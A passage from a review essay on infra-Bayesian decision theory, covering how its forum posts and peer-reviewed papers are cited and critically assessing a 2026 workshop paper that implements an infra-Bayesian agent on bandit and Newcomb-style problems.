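Other papers on the subject also get more attention than hers. Hanneke and colleagues call Joshi and colleagues' *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) the closest to their own work and devote a paragraph to it, although it appeared four months after Kosoy's preprint. Pour and colleagues extend one of that paper's theorems from finite to infinite classes, which resolves one of its open questions. They also reuse proof techniques from *Online Learning with Set-valued Feedback*, which appeared at COLT in 2024. All these learners give a single answer, so a theorem about one is often relevant to the others. Kosoy's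 learner has a different task, which probably explains the difference in attention better than her background on the forum does.

Hanneke has written several papers with Shay Moran, and Kosoy is a PhD student in Moran's group. A learning theorist in that network could easily come across her paper without having heard of infra-Bayesianism.

### A workshop paper that cites only the posts

The workshop paper by Aryal and colleagues has 15 authors, none of whom wrote any of the posts or papers discussed so far. Five of the 14 entries in its reference list are forum posts: the introduction to the 2020 sequence, two of Gelb's posts, *Basic Inframeasure Theory* and Kosoy's 2023 survey of her research agenda. The list does not include the journal article or the COLT papers.

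Aryal and colleagues depend on the posts for their mathematics. An infradistribution is in general an infinite set of a-measures, which no program can store. *Basic Inframeasure Theory* shows that only the minimal points of the set affect its lower expectations. For example, if the set contains a distribution with offset 0 and the same distribution with offset 0.2, the second always gives a value 0.2 higher, so it never determines the minimum and the program can drop it. Aryal and colleagues also drop any minimal point that is a mixture of others. This leaves a short list of a-measures to store, and they apply the update rule from the posts to each one.

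Aryal and colleagues could not have taken offsets or the update rule from the peer-reviewed papers, which contain neither. It is harder to understand why their survey of earlier work cites only three forum posts for the theory's "regret-style guarantees". By then, the journal article and the COLT 2025 paper had been out for about a year, with stronger regret bounds than anything in the 2020 sequence. Those bounds were directly relevant, since they test their agent on bandit problems.

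They also cite a 2026 paper by Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian on domain theory (a mathematical account of how partial information becomes more precise) and credal sets. The forum sequence has had a post on inframeasures and domain theory since March 2021, so the two lines of work clearly overlap. But this citation doesn't show that Edalat and his co-authors know about the posts.

### Why totals would mislead

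Citation indexes are designed for journals and conference proceedings, and this body of work fits them badly. The bandit thesis and the bandit article share a main title and most of their content. Appel and Kosoy cite the thesis, as "Kosoy (2024)", because the article had not yet come out. Kosoy and Pathak cite both. From these two citing papers, an index that treats the thesis and the article as separate works would count two citations of the thesis and one of the article, while an index that merges them would count two in total.

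Citations of the posts are even harder to count. In their reference list, Aryal and colleagues list Appel under his own name for one post and as "Diffractor" for another, so software that matches names would count him as two people. The list also dates the first of these posts to September 2020, although it went up on 27 August.

A search for "infra-Bayesian" will find the forum post *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, which announces the COLT 2025 paper, but the paper's title in the proceedings doesn't include that word. Kosoy and Pathak also explain in their abstract that "imprecise bandits" were later renamed "robust bandits". The nLab entry on *Infra-Bayesianism* doesn't lead to the papers because it was last revised in May 2023, a year before the thesis.

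The posts have also had five more years to attract readers. The journal article appeared in July 2025, so a theorist who started on a follow-up then might only just have finished. Researchers also have to cite whichever source contains the result they need, such as a post for the update rule or a paper for a √T regret bound. Even with equal time, then, a higher total for the posts would not show that researchers prefer forum posts to refereed papers.

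### Whether the work builds on itself

One worry is that theory published on forums doesn't accumulate, because authors set out their own frameworks and nobody proves new theorems in anyone else's. In 2023, Matolcsi advised newcomers to try to build their own theory before spending months on infra-Bayesianism, which would encourage this pattern if people took it literally.

On the bandit problem, Appel and Kosoy improved the regret bound, and Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm. Each result answered a question the thesis had left open, and both depended on precise definitions from the earlier work. Aryal and colleagues also built on the posts, turning a theorem from 2020 into a program without help from a more recent paper.

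But Kosoy is an author at every step of the bandit work. The outsiders in the table have used the posts, mentioned one of the papers or worked on related problems without citing either, and none of them has extended a theorem from the three peer-reviewed papers. Later work does build on earlier results, but in the peer-reviewed literature this still depends on Kosoy and her co-authors. Others have plenty of open problems to work on, such as the gap between Appel and Kosoy's upper and lower bounds. Kosoy and Pathak also suggest that their techniques might lead to efficient algorithms for the more general setting of the COLT 2025 paper.

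## The first implementation by a wider group

None of the three peer-reviewed papers contains an experiment, so until 2026 the case for infra-Bayesianism rested on proofs and worked examples. In May of that year, Aryal and colleagues presented a program that stores infra-Bayesian beliefs, updates them and acts on them. They call it the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. They make the stronger claim in their title that such agents outperform classical reinforcement learning in worst-case robustness.

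The work came out of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), a part-time, remote programme that pairs aspiring researchers with mentors for three months. Paul Rapoport of the University of Chicago was the mentor. *SPAR Spring 2026* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) advertised more than 130 projects for the February to May round. It said that applicants did not need research experience and that many successful participants had none.

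A workshop at the Reinforcement Learning Conference (RLC) in Montréal accepted the paper for its meeting on 15 August 2026. The topic suits the workshop, *Finding the Frame*, which invites papers that question the basic concepts of reinforcement learning. The review was lighter than at a journal or COLT. RLC's *Reviewing Process* describes a quick check for completeness, length and scope, then about two weeks of double-blind review by the organizers, their advisory board and volunteers.

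### How the agent works

The agent stores only the a-measures that can determine a lower expectation, and builds its beliefs from them in two ways. A classical mixture averages hypotheses with prior weights, as a Bayesian would. A Knightian mixture puts hypotheses into one set without weights, and the agent uses the lowest expected value among them. Suppose an arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 under one hypothesis and 0.7 under another, and 0 otherwise. A classical mixture with equal weights is a single a-measure, under which the arm's value is 0.5. The Knightian mixture contains two a-measures, and the arm's value is 0.3.

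The agent can nest these mixtures, but the lists of a-measures may grow quickly. A classical mixture needs an a-measure for each way of picking one from every hypothesis being mixed, so mixing ten hypotheses with two a-measures each can produce 1,024. Aryal and colleagues list small hypothesis spaces among the limits of their program.

Each a-measure also contains a probability distribution over infinite histories, which the program has to abbreviate. For an arm that pays 1 or 0 independently in each round, the order of the results doesn't matter, so the program records only the number of pulls N and the number of payouts R. If an a-measure mixes reward probabilities pᵢ with weights cᵢ, the probability of a given history is

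Σ cᵢ · pᵢ^R · (1 − pᵢ)^(N − R)

Within one a-measure, an arm's chance of paying out starts with equal weights on 0.3 and 0.7. Two payouts in three pulls have a likelihood of 0.063 under the first value and 0.147 under the second. Bayes' rule therefore changes the weights to 0.3 and 0.7, and the arm's chance of paying out on the next pull becomes 0.58.

In every round, the agent does the following:

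1. It goes through a list of candidate policies, some of which choose at random between actions, and computes the lower expectation of each.
2. It selects the policy with the highest lower expectation and draws an action from it.
3. After the observation, it applies the infra-Bayesian update to every stored a-measure and renormalizes the set.

The agent only needs to update the a-measures it has stored, because the raw update is linear. An a-measure that was a mixture of two others before the update is still a mixture of them afterwards, so the agent never has to add back one it had dropped.

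To check the program, Aryal and colleagues gave the infra-Bayesian agent a single a-measure, built from the same grid of reward probabilities and the same uniform prior that an ordinary Bayesian agent used. They ran both agents on four two-armed bandits with matching random numbers, and the regret and arm-choice curves coincided exactly. The theory predicts this result, because with one a-measure there is no worst case to take. The match suggests that the code handles the Bayesian special case correctly, but this test cannot show an advantage over Bayesian agents.

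### Two arms with unpredictable rewards

In the next experiment, arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change every round, and an adversary may be choosing them. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the guaranteed averages, 0.3 and 0.4, and always pulls arm 2.

The classical agents in the comparison are each certain of one corner of the permitted range. An agent certain that the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4 pulls arm 1, and no observation can change its belief, because Bayes' rule never changes a probability of one. It does worst when the true values are 0.3 and 0.8, where it loses 0.5 per round compared with the better arm. The infra-Bayesian agent does worst at 0.7 and 0.4, where it loses 0.3 per round. Over 1,000 rounds, these worst-case losses add up to 500 for the classical agent and 300 for the infra-Bayesian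 agent.

This is a weak comparison, because arm 2 gives more reward at the other three corners, so agents certain of those corners choose the same arm as the infra-Bayesian. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior over the whole range would also lead to arm 2. They argue that the Bayesian has to choose a prior and might choose badly, whereas the infra-Bayesian can use the intervals as they are. That is convenient when nothing supports one prior over another.

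The experiment also mixes two measures of robustness. Always pulling arm 2 gives the highest guaranteed reward, but Aryal and colleagues plot regret relative to the better arm, and another policy has lower worst-case regret. An agent that pulls arm 1 with probability 3/8 each round loses, on average, at most 5/8 × 0.3 = 0.1875 per round when arm 1 is better and at most 3/8 × 0.5 = 0.1875 when arm 2 is. Its guaranteed reward is slightly lower, at 0.3625 instead of 0.4. The claim in the title therefore holds here for guaranteed reward, but for regret it holds only against the agent that chose arm 1.

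Aryal and colleagues make clear that this experiment does not test learning. Even if arm 1 gives higher rewards for a long time, their agent stays with arm 2, because an adversary might be luring it to switch. They call this behaviour correct, and I agree that it is for an agent whose only hypothesis is the pair of intervals.

### Newcomb's problem with an unreliable predictor

Aryal and colleagues then use a small version of Newcomb's problem. The open box holds $1, and the closed box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to leave the open box behind. The agent may randomize, taking only the closed box with probability p. The predictor reads p, not the final choice, and has an accuracy α between 0.5 (pure guessing) and 1. It predicts "one box" with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α, so the agent's expected reward is

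11 − 10α + p · (20α − 11)

When α is above 0.55, the factor after p is positive, so the agent should always take one box. Below 0.55 it should always take both, and at exactly 0.55 every policy earns $5.50. At an accuracy of 0.9, one-boxing earns $9 on average and two-boxing $2. The threshold depends on the stakes, and would be 0.5005 with the traditional $1,000 and $1 million.

In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy at each accuracy tested. But it had received the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and a description of how the predictor works in advance. Aryal and colleagues write that there is nothing to learn in this setting, and the program does not update its beliefs. There is also no Knightian uncertainty, so the lower expectation is just the expected reward. Any program that computed the formula above for each p and took the maximum would do equally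 well. The agent doesn't need the Nirvana trick either, because the programmers wrote the predictor's response to the policy into its model.

The agent does need to evaluate whole policies. If a learner instead compares the two actions while its policy stays fixed, the content of the closed box doesn't depend on which action it draws, so taking both boxes always looks $1 better. Aryal and colleagues cite a theorem that such learners can settle only on "ratifiable" policies, which are those that still look best to an agent that knows it is following them. One-boxing is not ratifiable, although it earns more. The same difficulty could arise outside thought experiments. If other drivers know that an autonomous car always brakes for them, they may cut in front of it more often, and a learner that takes their behaviour as given will miss the benefit of yielding less often.

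Aryal and colleagues write in the abstract that their agent outperforms classical decision theory agents, but they argue for this rather than simulate it. A causal decision theory agent counts only what its action causes, so it takes both boxes and earns less than it would with one box whenever the predictor is accurate enough. An evidential decision theory agent chooses the action that is the best evidence of a good outcome. It values one box at 10α and two boxes at 11 − 10α, so it switches at an accuracy of 0.55, as the infra-Bayesian agent does. These two agents make the same choice at every other accuracy, so the experiment can't be used to distinguish them.

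A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, a forum post explaining the theory, had the same suspicion about the original Newcomb's problem, where the infra-Bayesian procedure looked equivalent to evidential decision theory with no credence in worlds where the prediction is wrong. Aryal and colleagues answer that evidential decision theory one-boxes for the wrong reason and can choose wrongly in similar problems. They also report that their approach finds the best policy in other games with predictors, including some where the agent has to randomize.

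XOR blackmail would distinguish the two better. A reliable predictor sends a homeowner a letter demanding $1,000 only if either the house has termites or the homeowner will pay, but not both. An evidential agent pays because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. Refusing is the better policy, since paying doesn't affect whether there are termites.

*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers XOR blackmail, counterfactual mugging and several versions of Newcomb's problem as situations that an agent meets repeatedly and must learn about. This is closer to Kosoy's proposed test of whether an agent can learn to do well. A 2025 blog post, *Why Infrabayesian Epistemics Should Permit Winning At Causally-Weird Decision Theory Puzzles*, tries to explain such learning by the fact that infra-Bayesian probabilities need not add up to 1. Its writer ends up unsure that the connection holds,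 and testing an agent that knows the whole problem from the start cannot settle the question.

### The trap bandit

The last experiment does involve both learning and Knightian uncertainty. One arm yields 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world may also be risky, in which case the 0.7 arm occasionally yields −1,000.

The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm gives more reward, but does not assign a probability to whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents have a prior over both. Some are greedy, meaning they always take the action with the highest expected reward. Others use Thompson sampling, meaning they draw one hypothesis at random according to its current probability and act as if it were true. Aryal and colleagues measure regret relative to the best policy for someone who knows the true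 world.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for "risky" | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
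| 1% | infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

These figures fit runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the trap has a 1% chance of catastrophe. A pull then costs 10 on average and brings in 0.4 more than the other arm, for a net loss of 9.6. The median infra-Bayesian run in mostly risky worlds thus contains one pull of the trap, made before the agent knows which arm is which. The greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior typically keeps pulling until a catastrophe proves that the world is risky, which takes more than 60 pulls in the median run. (Regret here counts expected losses, so a run of 100 lucky pulls scores 960, more than a run with an early catastrophe.)

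The large gap in the table, 9.6 against 609.6, depends on how wrong the prior is. Since the trap's penalty is 10 per pull and the better arm's advantage is 0.4, a greedy Bayesian avoids the better arm as soon as it considers a risky world more than about 4% likely, even while it is still learning which arm has the higher reward. A Bayesian who started with even odds would therefore have been about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian. Aryal and colleagues tested only priors of 99% and 1%. A designer who had never seen a catastrophe might well choose 1%, so the failure is realistic, but it requires a prior close to that low.

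The infra-Bayesian agent's worst case is always the risky world, so it behaves like a Bayesian who is almost sure the world is risky. Its results match those of the greedy Bayesian with the 99% prior in every column. It does badly in mostly safe worlds because it learns which arm gives the higher reward and then avoids it. An agent can lose at most 0.4 per round in a safe world, or 40 over 100 rounds, and the median infra-Bayesian run loses 39.6.

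The percentiles leave out the rare risky worlds, where the greedy Bayesian with a 1% prior still loses about 600. These worlds make up only 1% of the total, so they add about 6 to its average regret, which is still several times lower than the infra-Bayesian's. Aryal and colleagues present the difference as what an agent loses by allowing for Knightian uncertainty in a relatively safe setting.

The designer can leave some probabilities open but still has to choose which dangers the set includes, and the protection depends on that choice. If the agent also had to allow for a trap on the lower-paying arm, the policy with the best worst case would be to toss a coin between the arms. In a risky world, the agent would then pull the trapped arm about half the time until a catastrophe showed which arm it was.

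The agent can keep playing after it loses 1,000, so the trap, despite its name, does not cause the irreversible harm that Matolcsi had in mind.

### Why the experiments do not test the regret theorems

Aryal and colleagues write that their regret bounds improve on those of classical reinforcement learning but remain linear, though they don't prove any bound. Linear regret here doesn't conflict with the √T rates in the peer-reviewed papers, because those papers define regret differently, as the shortfall from the maximin value. In the experiment with two intervals, that value is 0.4 per round, and always pulling arm 2 earns at least this much on average in every permitted environment. By this definition, the agent has zero regret from the first round, even though it loses 0.3 per round compared with the better arm.

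The trap bandit shows the same difference. If "arm 1 gives more reward, and the world may be safe or risky" is a single imprecise hypothesis, its maximin value is 0.3, which the agent gets by pulling arm 2. By the maximin standard, the 39.6 that the agent loses in safe worlds hardly counts.

The theorems would require more if "the world is safe" were a separate hypothesis in the class. An algorithm with low regret would then eventually have to earn close to 0.7 per round in safe worlds. The agent of Aryal and colleagues cannot do this because it avoids the only arm that could show whether the world is safe. IUCB and E2D can both gather such evidence. An optimistic algorithm like IUCB would start by assuming the world is safe and pull the better-paying arm until the results ruled this out. In a risky world, it would at first act much like the Bayesian with the bad prior. The goal of low regret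 in the long run therefore conflicts here with caution in the first 100 rounds.

The runs are also far too short for the theorems to constrain the results. Appel and Kosoy assume rewards between 0 and 1, but here they span 1,001 units. Scaled to this range, even a bound of √T with no constants would allow a regret of about 10,000 over 100 rounds, and no agent in the table could lose more than 960.

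An experiment to test the theorems would have to run one of the published algorithms, measure its regret against the maximin value and vary the number of rounds. It would also have to look for hypotheses on which the algorithm does badly, because the guarantee Kosoy describes in *linear infra bayesian bandits* is for the worst hypothesis in a class. There was less to test for infra-Bayesian learners in general, at least in 2023. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a technical companion to Matolcsi's critical review, calls the general guarantees provable at the time "pretty weak".

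The experiments also don't really test the update rule, which the peer-reviewed papers leave out. Offsets keep an agent to its original plan, but renormalization removes them when there is only one a-measure, and in Newcomb's problem the agent doesn't update. Only the trap bandit combines learning with several a-measures, but Aryal and colleagues don't compare their agent with one that updates each distribution separately and discards the offsets. A program could make that comparison on the coin example from the 2020 introduction, where the two methods lead to different choices.

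### Work after the prototype

Aryal and colleagues want to extend the agent to decisions with several steps, and report that some of this work has begun. They also list continuous states, large hypothesis classes and function approximation (using a model such as a neural network instead of a table of values) as open problems. Part of the mathematics for multi-step decisions already exists. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* includes an algorithm that finds an optimal policy when each step has a credal set of possible next states and the number of steps is finite. It also shows how to merge states and leave the details of their behaviour open while keeping some guarantees about the original problem, which could help keep a program small.

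No second implementation and no published study using the team's code seems to have appeared by December 2026. *Infra-Bayesianism* lists an earlier proposal, from August 2022, for a practical test of the definition of an agent in infra-Bayesian physicalism, a part of the theory that the SPAR agent does not implement. The traffic lights, household robots and drug doses in the peer-reviewed papers are still illustrations, and the only known practical use of infra-Bayesianism is in small simulations with two choices per round.
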